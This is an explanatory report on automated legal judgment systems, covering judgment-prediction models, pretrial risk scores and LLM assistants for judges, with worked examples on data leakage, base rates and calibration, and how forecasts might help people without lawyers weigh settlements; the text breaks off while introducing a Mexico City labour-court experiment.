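# Automated legal judgment systems as assistants to lay people and professionals: the case for using them and the risks

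## What are automated legal judgment systems, and who are they for?

An automated legal judgment system is software that takes information about a case and returns a predicted outcome, a risk score, a recommendation or a draft decision. Some systems are for the parties to a dispute and their lawyers, and others are for judges and arbitrators. Supporters argue that these systems can help people without a lawyer understand their legal position and help overloaded courts work faster. Critics doubt their accuracy and fairness, fear that users will defer to them, and question whether they belong in court. More than 60 per cent of the US federal judges who answered a recent survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

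The term "automated legal judgment system" covers very different kinds of software, and evidence about a risk score mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot that drafts judgments. It helps to distinguish the main designs before asking how well any of them works.

### Models that predict a court's decision

Legal judgment prediction (LJP) is the research task of predicting a court's decision from a description of the case. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) describe the usual method in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. Researchers take cases that a court has already decided, copy the description of the facts from each judgment, and label it with the result, such as "violation" or "no violation" of an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. They then use these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed categories. Training adjusts the program's internal weights so that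 it associates patterns in the wording with the labels. Finally, the researchers run the classifier on cases not used in training and count how often its label matches the court's decision.

*Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a Chinese competition in which each program received the facts of a criminal case and had to return the relevant articles of the criminal law (out of 183), the charges (out of 202) and the prison term in months. The facts came from the judgment itself, which the court wrote after reaching its verdict, and this matters a great deal for how far one can trust the test scores.

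### Tools that score a defendant's risk

A risk assessment tool estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend. It predicts a person's conduct, whereas LJP predicts a court's decision. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which some US courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, is essentially a table of points. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) explains the scoring. For the risk of missing a hearing, a charge already pending at the time of arrest adds one point and any prior conviction adds another. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, two or more add four, and an older missed hearing adds one. A defendant with a pending charge, a prior conviction and one recent missed hearing has four of a possible seven points, which converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Without the missed hearing,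 the same defendant would have two points and a score of 3.

A clerk could do this on paper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. They add that most risk tools now in use rely on older statistical methods like this one, and that they found only one real use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

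### Assistants built on language models

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. An LLM assistant uses such a model for legal research, summaries, checks or drafts. JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges in Pakistan, is a well-documented example. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and later ran a national trial of it, as they describe in *Courts of Tomorrow*.

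JudgeGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them. Its collection holds 129,235 documents, nearly all judicial opinions, along with 943 statutes. The developers split each one into passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When a judge types a question, a keyword search ranks the passages, and the system attaches the top ten to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes, which the judge can open to read the source. A standing instruction, hidden from the user, directs the model to cite only the cases supplied to it.

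The output is prose without a score, and the judge has to check it by reading. Users can also ask a language model for a forecast, so the distinction between an assistant and a prediction model has become less clear.

One useful way to sort these systems is by how easily anyone can check their outputs. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, point out that some tasks, such as sorting requests for help by area of law, usually have a clear correct answer, while a legal filing has none, because reasonable lawyers disagree on strategy. A forecast can eventually be checked against the actual outcome, although the software may never receive some of the information behind that outcome.

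### Who would use them, and for what

Much of the research is vague about who these systems are for. Zhong and colleagues intend them for both people unfamiliar with the law and professionals who want a reference, while Medvedeva and McBride complain that most papers just name "legal professionals" as the beneficiaries. Lay people and professionals want different things and have different documents.

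A person in a dispute wants to know whether to sue, settle, appeal or give up. Many are self-represented litigants, who conduct a court case without a lawyer (US sources say "pro se"). They already look for help online. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2019 US survey in which 31 per cent had used the internet for legal advice and 29 per cent had used a lawyer. They can give a system their own account, perhaps with some letters or an earlier ruling. *LexPilot* (2026) notes that most prediction methods assume a case description written by a professional, and so overlook the incomplete accounts that lay people give.

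Lawyers forecast outcomes as part of their work, although Medvedeva and McBride hesitate to call it prediction. They rarely say simply "win" or "lose", since the law may change or the court may not accept the client's version of events. Software could give a firm a second estimate to compare with its own, made from the documents it holds at that stage. Some products base their forecasts on other information. In *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning*, Zeleznikow (2023) describes Lex Machina, a commercial service for intellectual property litigation that used the identity and record of the judge, the parties and their law firms, and left out the merits of the case. Such a forecast may help a lawyer decide where to file, but it gives the client no legal reason for the predicted outcome.

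Judges and court clerks have the whole case file but are short of time. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, about 82 per cent of them in trial courts, and fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 22 in the European Union. The judges in the JudgeGPT trial reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. A tool that reduces those hours has obvious appeal. It is stranger to offer judges a forecast of the verdict, which is a guess at their own decision based on what other judges decided before. Medvedeva and McBride oppose giving judges such forecasts, even to check a decision already in draft.

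US federal judges report using AI in ways that fit this picture. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) gives the details behind the Northwestern figure. Of 502 judges selected at random, 112 replied. Thirty per cent used AI for legal research and 15.5 per cent for reviewing documents. Only 1.8 per cent, or about two people, used it to draft documents filed in a case, and the same share used it to "make decisions". Daily users made up 5.4 per cent. Judges with strong views may have been more likely to reply, so these numbers are rough.

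### Assistant or replacement

An automated legal judgment system can assist a person, who weighs its output with everything else they know and then decides, or it can replace that person, so that its output is the decision. These uses need different evidence. To justify a replacement, its supporters must show that it decides at least as well as the person it displaces, and they must also answer objections that would apply even to a very accurate machine. To justify an assistant, they must show that people decide better with it than without it, or equally well in less time. An accurate tool can fail that test if its users ignore it or follow it only when it is wrong.

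Most of the systems in courts today are assistants, at least officially. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* says that the scores do not replace judicial discretion, and it requires each locality to write its own policy matching scores to release conditions.

Other systems come closer to deciding cases themselves. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The software organises the papers and reasons through the case. A human arbitrator then reviews the analysis, revises it if necessary and issues the binding award, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The software is formally an assistant, but whether it is one in practice depends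 on how closely the arbitrators read its analysis and how often they change it.

Full replacement has been rarer, and one public example went badly. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, thousands of people received notices that they owed money to the welfare agency Centrelink, and Zeleznikow faults the scheme for leaving that decision to a computer system. Researchers have nonetheless begun to study full replacement in courts, as in *Judge AI* (2026), a case study of large language models in the role of judge.

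For lay people, the more pressing question is often whether software can replace a lawyer. The US company DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and in January 2023 its chief executive offered a million dollars to any lawyer who would wear an earpiece and repeat the software's arguments before the US Supreme Court. Kapoor and colleagues report that he soon backed down and that the company renamed the product an "AI consumer champion" on its website.

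### From punched cards to chatbots

*Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) traces attempts to predict judgments back to 1957, when Fred Kort gave numerical values to the facts in some US Supreme Court cases and used them to predict the outcomes of the rest. In 1963, Stuart Nagel compared three statistical methods on 149 of the Court's civil liberties cases, with one punched card per case.

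The next generation of researchers tried to write the law as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". TAXMAN (1977) reasoned about the taxation of corporate reorganisations, and a well-known program of 1986 encoded the British Nationality Act to check whether a person was entitled to citizenship. These legal expert systems applied rules that people had written and did not learn from past cases. The RAND Corporation built similar programs in the 1980s to help settle product liability and asbestos claims. Zeleznikow objects that the nationality program treats law as straightforward and unambiguous. Rules also work poorly where a statute lists the relevant factors without specifying how to combine them, as in dividing property after a divorce. His group's Split-Up system, built in Australia in the 1990s, addressed that problem by learning from judgments. The group had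 access to 400 family law cases, but only 103 dealt solely with property. Three people read those 103 and recorded 94 variables from each by hand.

Risk scores developed separately, from clinical psychology and criminology. One of the most widely used, the Level of Service Inventory, dates from the 1990s.

Large datasets changed the forecasting work. China publishes its judgments online by the million, and *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of more than 2.6 million criminal cases labelled with the relevant articles of law, charges and prison terms. A competition based on the dataset drew 601 teams. Of the 171 prediction papers that Medvedeva and McBride later reviewed, 78 concerned Chinese courts. General-purpose language models followed, along with assistants that judges can question in ordinary language. Before the Pakistani trial began, only about a quarter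 of the participating judges were familiar with tools such as ChatGPT.

### Three questions to ask of any system

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the evidence on risk assessment tools into three categories. Predictive validity is how well a tool predicts on its own. AI-versus-Human evidence compares the tool's predictions with those of an unaided person. AI-plus-Human evidence concerns what happens to decisions when a person sees the tool's output but still makes the final decision.

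A tool and a judge can reach different predictions because they draw on different inputs. If X is the recorded facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal history, the tool's prediction is a function of these alone, f(X). The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information missing from the record, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the effect of fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. U gives the judge an advantage and ε reduces it, so either could be more accurate. Combining the two could keep the judge's extra information while reducing the noise, but it could also change nothing if judges disregard good advice.

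Dyevre and Shahvaroughi designed the scheme for criminal justice, where researchers can count missed hearings and new arrests. It fits the other systems less well. A model that forecasts judgments is fairly compared with a lawyer making the same forecast, because the court's decision is itself the right answer. Research and drafting often have no agreed answer to score against, so researchers use substitute measures such as the number of cases resolved, the rate of appeals or experts' ratings of the writing.

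### Accuracy, errors and the base rate

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so it does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. If a tool flags defendants it predicts will reoffend, a false positive is a person it flags who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a person it does not flag who does reoffend. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in the whole group.

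The table uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 released defendants, 50 go on to reoffend, so the base rate is 5 per cent.

| Rule | Flagged, reoffended | Flagged, did not (false positives) | Not flagged, reoffended (false negatives) | Not flagged, did not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 | 950 | 95.0% |
| Flag only high scores | 30 | 80 | 20 | 870 | 90.0% |
| Flag medium and high scores | 42 | 208 | 8 | 742 | 78.4% |

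The rule that flags nobody has the highest accuracy but is useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise warn that where fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 per cent of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate. The low base rate also explains why, even under the stricter of the two working rules, only 30 of the 110 people flagged went on to reoffend.

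Moving from the second rule to the third catches 12 more reoffenders and wrongly flags 128 more people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs a crime against a needless detention, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of cut-off as a question of values that statistics cannot settle.

The same terms apply to forecasts of a court's decision, but the errors have different consequences. A false positive can lead a tenant with a losing case to sue and face fees and months of worry, while a false negative can lead someone with a good claim to drop it. The base rate matters here too. In the Chinese criminal data, the ten most common charges account for over 79 per cent of cases and the ten least common for about 0.12 per cent, so a program could misjudge every case involving those rare charges with little effect on its overall accuracy.

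## How accurate are their predictions before a case is decided?

Forecasts made while a case is still open are much less accurate than the headline figures suggest. Sulea and colleagues reported 99 per cent accuracy for French courts in 2017, and Quemy and Wrembel reported 98 per cent for the European Court of Human Rights in 2022. Medvedeva and McBride cite both in their survey, and argue that most papers of this kind did not forecast anything, because the programs received text that the court wrote after reaching its decision. This flaw, called data leakage, means a system is tested with information that would not exist when someone needs a real prediction.

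### How a finished judgment reveals its outcome

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese rent dispute that shows how the leak happens. A landlord sued a restaurant tenant for 142,082 yuan in rent, fees and penalties. The tenant produced a closure application and chat messages to show that it had moved out on 31 May 2023. The landlord said the tenant was still there on 7 July. A lawyer who is asked for a forecast at this stage must guess which account the judge will believe.

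The judge found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and so owed rent for June, and awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan. There was no settled version of the facts until this ruling. Judges also leave out facts that do not bear on the legal rules they consider relevant. *The Law and NLP* (Mahari, Ash and colleagues, 2023) adds that judges typically write their account of the facts with an outcome in mind, so the facts in a judgment are not neutral. (NLP is natural language processing, the computer analysis of text.)

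Researchers train and test their programs on the facts sections of judgments, which courts write after deciding the case. Even in judgments a program has not seen, the same wording goes with the same results, so the program scores well. A lawyer with a live case has no such text to enter, so the score is weak evidence of how the program would perform for that lawyer.

Some of the clues have nothing to do with law. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that the word "represented" strongly predicted the result in a well-known dataset. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were complaints that the Court had rejected as inadmissible, often on procedural grounds, and the dataset labelled these "no violation". The facts section of an inadmissible case nearly always opens with a stock sentence giving the applicant's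 name, nationality and legal representative. In other cases that sentence is in a separate section, which the dataset omits. The facts also started at a lower paragraph number in the inadmissible cases, so a program could do well just by recognising the layout.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how well programs can predict outcomes using such clues. They used 33,158 individual claims, such as unfair dismissal or unpaid wages, from UK Employment Tribunal judgments. For each claim, the programs received a short description and a summary of the facts, and had to answer "win", "loss" or "other".

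They scored the answers by F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the program's "win" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of actual wins that it found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so a program with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64. Watson's group calculated F1 for each of the three outcomes and took the average, which stops a common outcome from dominating the score.

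The researchers' best program scored 0.62. They then took the 5,000 phrases it used and picked out 200 three-word phrases that hinted at the result, such as "claimant failed to". A program trained on only those 200 scored 0.56. Law PhD students specialising in employment law, working from the same summaries, scored about 0.51. Because a program that saw only those phrases beat trained people, these scores are hard to read as a measure of legal skill.

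When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and trained the program again, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. Their conclusion that researchers can go on using finished judgments if they check them for leaks seems too generous, because deleting phrases does not undo the judge's choice of which facts to include. The list of phrases probably also included some harmless ones and missed some revealing ones. A language model drew it up, and a law professor agreed with its sorting of only 53 per cent of a sample of 30 phrases. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name of a wage claim, and a claimant might well write it on the form.

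### Tests on earlier documents, up to 2023

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers dating from 2014 to August 2023. Only 12 of them, about 7 per cent, used data suitable for predicting a decision, and only seven of those worked from text. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private.

The European Court of Human Rights offers the clearest comparison, because it publishes a summary of some applications soon after receiving them, long before any judgment. In 2021 Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on both versions of the facts. The best model reached an F1 of 0.92 on facts from final judgments and 0.64 on facts published beforehand. Leakage of the outcome into the final judgments may not explain the whole drop, because early documents can also lack information that properly influenced the decision, as Watson and colleagues point out. The cause hardly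 matters to someone who needs a forecast, since only the early documents exist before the case is decided.

Other well-designed studies from those years had similar results. McConnell and colleagues reached 61 per cent accuracy using the complaints that open US lawsuits, and Semo and colleagues reached 67 per cent using plaintiffs' claims. For the European Court, Medvedeva's group used the early summaries and reached 75 per cent in a 2020 study and 65 to 68 per cent in a 2021 follow-up. Accuracy across all 12 papers ranged from 56 to 79 per cent. The highest figure came from Chen and Eagel, who predicted US asylum decisions partly from data on the weather and news trends.

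Medvedeva and McBride recommend a stricter test, in which researchers collect the documents in cases that are still pending, record the system's forecasts and wait for the courts to rule. This takes years, which helps explain why so few have done it.

### What the newest systems are tested on

Systems have changed a great deal since 2023, though many of the tests are the same. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an agent that reasons in steps and decides what to look up in Chinese statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines. The training concentrates on writing better searches. For example, if a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it, whether he committed fraud or theft depends on whether the victim meant to give the phone up, so a search for "elements of the crime of fraud" doesn't address the right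 question.

The team tested the agent on 1,000 cases from CAIL2018, the Chinese criminal dataset, and 2,000 from CMDL, which has cases with several defendants. They sampled evenly across charges so that the agent could not score well just by knowing the common charges. It named the right charge in 79.4 per cent of the CAIL2018 cases and 84.4 per cent of the CMDL cases, and the right article of law in 82.1 and 85.7 per cent. It predicted the prison term correctly in only 22.1 and 25.6 per cent. BERT, a much older and simpler text classifier, got 76.4 per cent of the CAIL2018 charges right, so the agent's extra reasoning and searching added three points.

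These are not forecasts, because the agent starts from a description of facts that a court has already settled. In the phone example, the court had already established what the man did and what the victim intended, and establishing such facts is often the hardest part of a contested trial. Yang and colleagues say the system is solely for research and warn against using it as legal advice.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict judgments from what is known before the court has found the facts. For 657 Chinese civil cases, they gave language models either the facts as the court found them or only the plaintiff's claims and each side's list of evidence. The models predicted whether the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 55.8 per cent of the time from the court's facts and 50.7 per cent from the claims and evidence. Asking it to predict the facts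 first and then the judgment raised the second figure only to 51.5 per cent. Always answering "fully supported" would have been right for about 39 per cent of claims.

Even the evidence lists came from finished judgments, so a court had already summarised the evidence, and forecasts based on the parties' own papers might be less accurate. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far stronger models now exist. These may weigh conflicting evidence better, though they would still lack any documents that had not been filed.

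### Forecasting lawsuits from the papers filed so far

The best recent evidence on real forecasts comes from *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and court orders. At each new filing, a model estimated the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

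The model predicts mainly by comparing a case with earlier ones. A language model first answers fixed questions about each document, such as what area of law it concerns and what relief is sought, and writes a short summary. The system then finds the earlier cases whose papers most resemble those in the current case and calculates how often plaintiffs won them. It adds the type of parties, the state of any pending motions and the past records of the judge and law firms. Decision trees, a standard statistical technique, turn 98 such features into three probabilities.

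The researchers took three precautions against leakage. They removed the filing that recorded the outcome and everything else filed that day or later. They compared each case only with cases resolved before it began. They trained the model on the earliest 80 per cent of cases and tested it on the most recent 20 per cent.

The forecasts were right for 61 per cent of documents. Always guessing "settlement", the most common outcome in the test cases, would have been right for 45 per cent. A version given only basic features, such as the area of law and the type of parties, was right for 58 per cent, so much of the gain came from simple information.

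A small group of cases was much more predictable than the average suggests. When the model gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90 per cent, it was right 97 per cent of the time, and when it gave a loss a probability that high, it was right 95 per cent of the time. Only about one document in twenty received such a confident forecast. Across all documents, the model's predictions of a win were right 77 per cent of the time, but it identified only 40 per cent of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win.

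To measure how uncertain each case was, Lera and colleagues used entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated on one outcome:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is. With three possible outcomes, it ranges from 0 for a certain forecast to about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent give 0.80. Average entropy was about 0.77 for the earliest documents and 0.88 for the latest, so forecasts were on average slightly more certain than that split at first and less certain by the end.

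Predictions did not become more certain as the case file grew. Among cases of the same final length, entropy, a measure of uncertainty, stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. Average entropy across all cases rose because easy cases ended early and left the hard ones behind. For the most uncertain cases, the full model, which had richer information, did no better than the basic one. Injury and other tort claims were the most predictable, while business, property and intellectual property disputes were the least.

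This could mean that the law leaves some disputes open, or that the decisive information never reaches the public file. Lera and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. They also count a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff if it appears in the file only as a dismissal, so some forecasts scored as wrong may have been right. The figures are specific to this model, and a current language model reading the whole file might extract more information from it. The researchers treat the measured predictability as a lower bound.

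### When the model may already know the answer

Testing language models on past cases brings another kind of leakage, because their training data may include the outcomes. Removing the verdict from the input does not prevent this.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that was asked to forecast the result of a federal appeal the Eleventh Circuit had decided in January 2018. The model correctly gave the appellant no chance of winning, but all five of its reasons described the court's decision, so its answer was not a forecast. When the researchers' method blocked information from after the forecast date, the estimate rose to 15 per cent, a forecast that still pointed to the correct result.

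Such "knowledge" can also be wrong. In a Social Security disability case that *TEMPO* (2026) describes, the model had to forecast as of 4 June 2018 but cited an appeal ruling from that August and a Supreme Court petition from that October. Those entries suggested that the claimant had lost, but she won.

The safest tests therefore use cases decided after the model's training ended. Several have used US Supreme Court cases. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on 15 years of the Court's filings, oral arguments and decisions, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model correctly predicted 82 per cent of case outcomes and 74 per cent of individual votes. A crowd of human forecasters correctly predicted 76 per cent of outcomes and 80 per cent of votes. The Court hears only about 60 argued cases a term, so the model's lead on outcomes is roughly four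 cases.

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four general language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every argued case of the following term. They found that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's normal ideological alignment, and the models predicted ideological splits too often, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Success at predicting Supreme Court decisions would also be weak evidence of accuracy on a debt claim in a county court because, as Mahari and colleagues note, the vast majority of disputes never reach the Supreme Court, and its reasoning is unlikely to represent that of lower courts.

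### How accurate are risk scores?

Risk assessment tools predict what a defendant will do, so researchers check them against later events. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who later reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, when a tool compares a person who goes on to have the predicted outcome with one who does not, it ranks the wrong person as higher risk about 27% of the time. For nine tools used in sentencing, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. These scores beat chance by a useful margin but leave much room for error about any one person.

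A tool can also rank people well and still exaggerate the danger they pose. A tool is well calibrated if, of the people to whom it assigns a 10 per cent risk, about 10 per cent reoffend. Few validation studies report calibration. Kapoor and colleagues cite Cook County, Illinois, where violent reoffending was a tenth as common as in the national data behind the Public Safety Assessment. If the national data implied that 20 of every 100 high scorers would commit a violent crime, the true figure in such a county might be nearer two, even if the tool ranked defendants just as well there.

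A more basic difficulty is that nobody observes reoffending directly. Studies use a missed hearing, a new arrest or a new conviction instead, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that they often pay too little attention to how those records come about. An arrest happens only if the police learn of a crime and act on it. The records therefore count people who offend without being caught as successes and people arrested by mistake as failures. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 released defendants commit a crime and the police arrest 40 of them. A tool that flagged exactly those 100 offenders would appear to have raised 60 false alarms. Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, a tool trained on arrests partly learns where the police go, which also matters for fairness between groups.

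There is also no data on whether defendants who stayed in jail would have reoffended if released. Forecasts of court decisions largely avoid these problems.

### What a "75 per cent accurate" forecast means for a claimant

Even a sound accuracy figure can mislead the person who receives the forecast. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people with a possible claim would win in court, and that a tool is right for 75 per cent of those who would win and 75 per cent of those who would lose. The tool would forecast a win for 300 people, but only 75 of them would win.

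| | Forecast "win" | Forecast "lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would win | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Would lose | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The tool tells 300 people that they will win, and only 75 of them do. Someone who reads "75 per cent accurate" next to the word "win" will probably assume a 75 per cent chance of winning. The real chance is 25 per cent. In symbols, if b is the share of claimants who would win,

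P(wins, given the forecast "win") = 0.75b / (0.75b + 0.25(1 − b)).

If 10 per cent of claimants would win (b = 0.1), the tool's "win" forecasts would be right 25 per cent of the time. That figure reaches 75 per cent only when half of all claimants would win. Plaintiffs won 22 per cent of the lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied, and at that base rate the forecasts would be right 46 per cent of the time.

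A "win" forecast still raises a claimant's estimated chance from 10 to 25 per cent, which might justify an hour with a lawyer. A "lose" forecast is right for 675 of 700 people (96 per cent), although 90 per cent of all claimants would lose. The other 25 people given that forecast have winning claims. A tool that reported "about one chance in four" alongside the base rate would mislead fewer people than one that reported only "win" or "lose".

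The base rate is hard to know because court records cover only people who filed a claim, and someone still deciding whether to sue may have a much weaker or stronger case than they did.

### Uses that survive, and the case for narrower tasks

Researchers who accept much of this criticism still see uses for prediction. Stiglitz uses forecasts to study the court itself. Adding oral arguments to the model's training data improved predictions a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Cases decided in June, which include many of the most controversial, were the easiest to predict. This kind of research can tolerate errors that would be serious for a litigant, because it depends more on the pattern across many votes than on any one forecast.

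Mahari and colleagues suggest that prediction might help with low-stakes disputes that would otherwise never reach a court, reveal a particular judge's habits or expose existing bias. But they list it among the applications that fail to help legal practitioners. About a fifth of the papers they reviewed dealt with prediction, more than with any other task. The senior lawyers they surveyed were more interested in document review, drafting and legal research.

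Lera and colleagues propose that insurers and lawyers use confident forecasts to sort cases and value settlements, and treat uncertain ones as a sign that the case needs legal judgment. This is a sensible way to use a model that is very reliable for one document in twenty, provided that users distinguish its confident forecasts from its uncertain ones.

Kapoor and colleagues would direct the effort towards narrower tasks, for which the software can have all the information it needs. Forecasting a judgment depends on testimony that nobody has yet given, on documents outside the file and on how a particular judge will read the law, whereas the information needed to check for a specific error can already be available. The US Social Security Administration uses a simple model to check draft decisions on benefits. It flags errors such as a denial that fails to address a medical problem the applicant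 had raised, an omission that would almost certainly lead an appeal court to send the case back. The software needs only the claim and the decision, and a member of staff can confirm the problem by reading both.

More than 86 per cent of US patent applications receive at least one initial rejection, and software that caught common mistakes before filing could save money for both applicants and the patent office. A well-tested prediction model could also learn which features of lawyers' briefs tend to accompany poor results and point them out to lawyers, who could ignore the suggestions.

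This argument concerns which tasks researchers can test properly, and it does not include measurements of how much time or money such checks save. A check for missing points also does not tell claimants whether they will win, which is what many of them most want to know. But its mistakes are easier to catch than a forecast's. If the software wrongly reports that a decision overlooked a back injury, anyone can turn to the page that discusses it, whereas a claimant who gives up after a mistaken forecast may never learn that the claim was good.

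## How could a forecast help a person without a lawyer?

Supporters of giving forecasts to lay people argue that most people with a civil legal problem, such as a dispute over rent, wages or debt, get little or no legal help. Without it they often don't know whether a claim is worth bringing, what a fair settlement would be or what evidence matters. Supporters say a forecast can tell them some of this even if it is often wrong. They also say that when both sides know roughly how a case is likely to end, they settle sooner, which saves them money and shortens the court's queue.

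### How many people go without help

Low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, according to Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans’ unmet civil legal needs* (2026). The corporation is the country's largest funder of civil legal aid, and the organisations it funds turn away 49 per cent of the eligible people who ask for help. The 92 per cent figure comes from an earlier study by the Legal Services Corporation (2022). The corporation quotes the figure in a request to Congress for about four times its current funding, so it has an interest in showing a large gap.

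People with middle incomes earn too much for this aid, which has a limit of $19,950 a year for a single person, and the US Constitution guarantees a lawyer only to people accused of a crime. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026) points out that the 52 per cent of US adults who count as middle class would almost certainly not get a free lawyer.

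Most poor Americans get little or no help with their legal problems, but the shortage is less extreme in England and Wales. Two-thirds of adults there had at least one legal issue over four years, according to a 2023 survey reported in the Legal Services Board's *Two in three people have legal problems*. Of these, 52 per cent got professional help and 38 per cent got no legal help at all. Among people whose needs went unmet, the Board found that the most common reason for not getting professional help was that they couldn't find anyone able or willing to give it.

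*JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) cites a 2009 Canadian study in which many people did nothing about their legal problem, often because they believed nothing could be done. A tool that corrected this belief would be useful even if it gave them little information about their chances of winning.

### What a forecast is worth in a settlement

Suppose that a tenant has a claim worth 4,000 if she wins, and that pursuing it costs her 600 whether she wins or loses. If p is her chance of winning, the claim is worth on average

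4,000p − 600.

At a 50 per cent chance of winning, the claim is worth 4,000 × 0.5 − 600 = 1,400, and at 70 per cent it is worth 2,200. If the landlord offers 1,800, she should accept if the forecast is 50 per cent and refuse if it is 70 per cent. At 60 per cent the claim is worth 1,800, so the two choices are equal.

The table shows what a wrong forecast costs her if she acts on it.

| True chance | Forecast | Her decision | Average result | Best available result | Cost of the error |
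|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | Refuses | 1,400 | 1,800 | 400 |
| 70% | 50% | Accepts | 1,800 | 2,200 | 400 |
| 30% | 70% | Refuses | 600 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 70% | Refuses | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

An error in the forecast matters only if it puts her on the wrong side of 60 per cent, and it then costs her 4,000 times the difference between her true chance and 60 per cent. A rough forecast is therefore good enough for many decisions, but a person needs a precise one when an offer is close to the claim's real value.

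If there is no settlement offer, the claim is worth bringing at any chance of winning above 15 per cent. A tool that reported "lose" to everyone with less than a 50 per cent chance of winning would lead a tenant with a 40 per cent chance to drop a claim worth 1,000 on average.

These averages leave out how much she can afford to lose. Even with a 70 per cent chance of winning, she would have a 30 per cent chance of ending up 600 poorer, and someone with no savings might sensibly take the 1,800. The averages are also too high if some tenants win but never get paid. In the Mexico City labour court described below, more than half of the workers who won a judgment recovered nothing. If only half of winning tenants collected, a claim with a 70 per cent chance of winning would be worth 800 on average, well below the 1,800 offer.

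The same arithmetic shows how a forecast might lead to a settlement. Suppose the landlord would also spend 600 on a hearing. A tenant who puts her chance of winning at 80 per cent will want at least 2,600. A landlord who puts it at 40 per cent will pay at most 2,200, so they cannot agree. If both accept a forecast of 60 per cent, any sum between 1,800 and 3,000 is better for both than a hearing.

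### An experiment in a labour court

The best test of this reasoning comes from Mexico City, where Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, gave forecasts to people with real disputes in a court that mainly handles dismissed workers' claims for severance pay. The parties were badly informed. Only 27 per cent of the workers surveyed knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' pay, and in the first round of the experiment the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 147 per cent.

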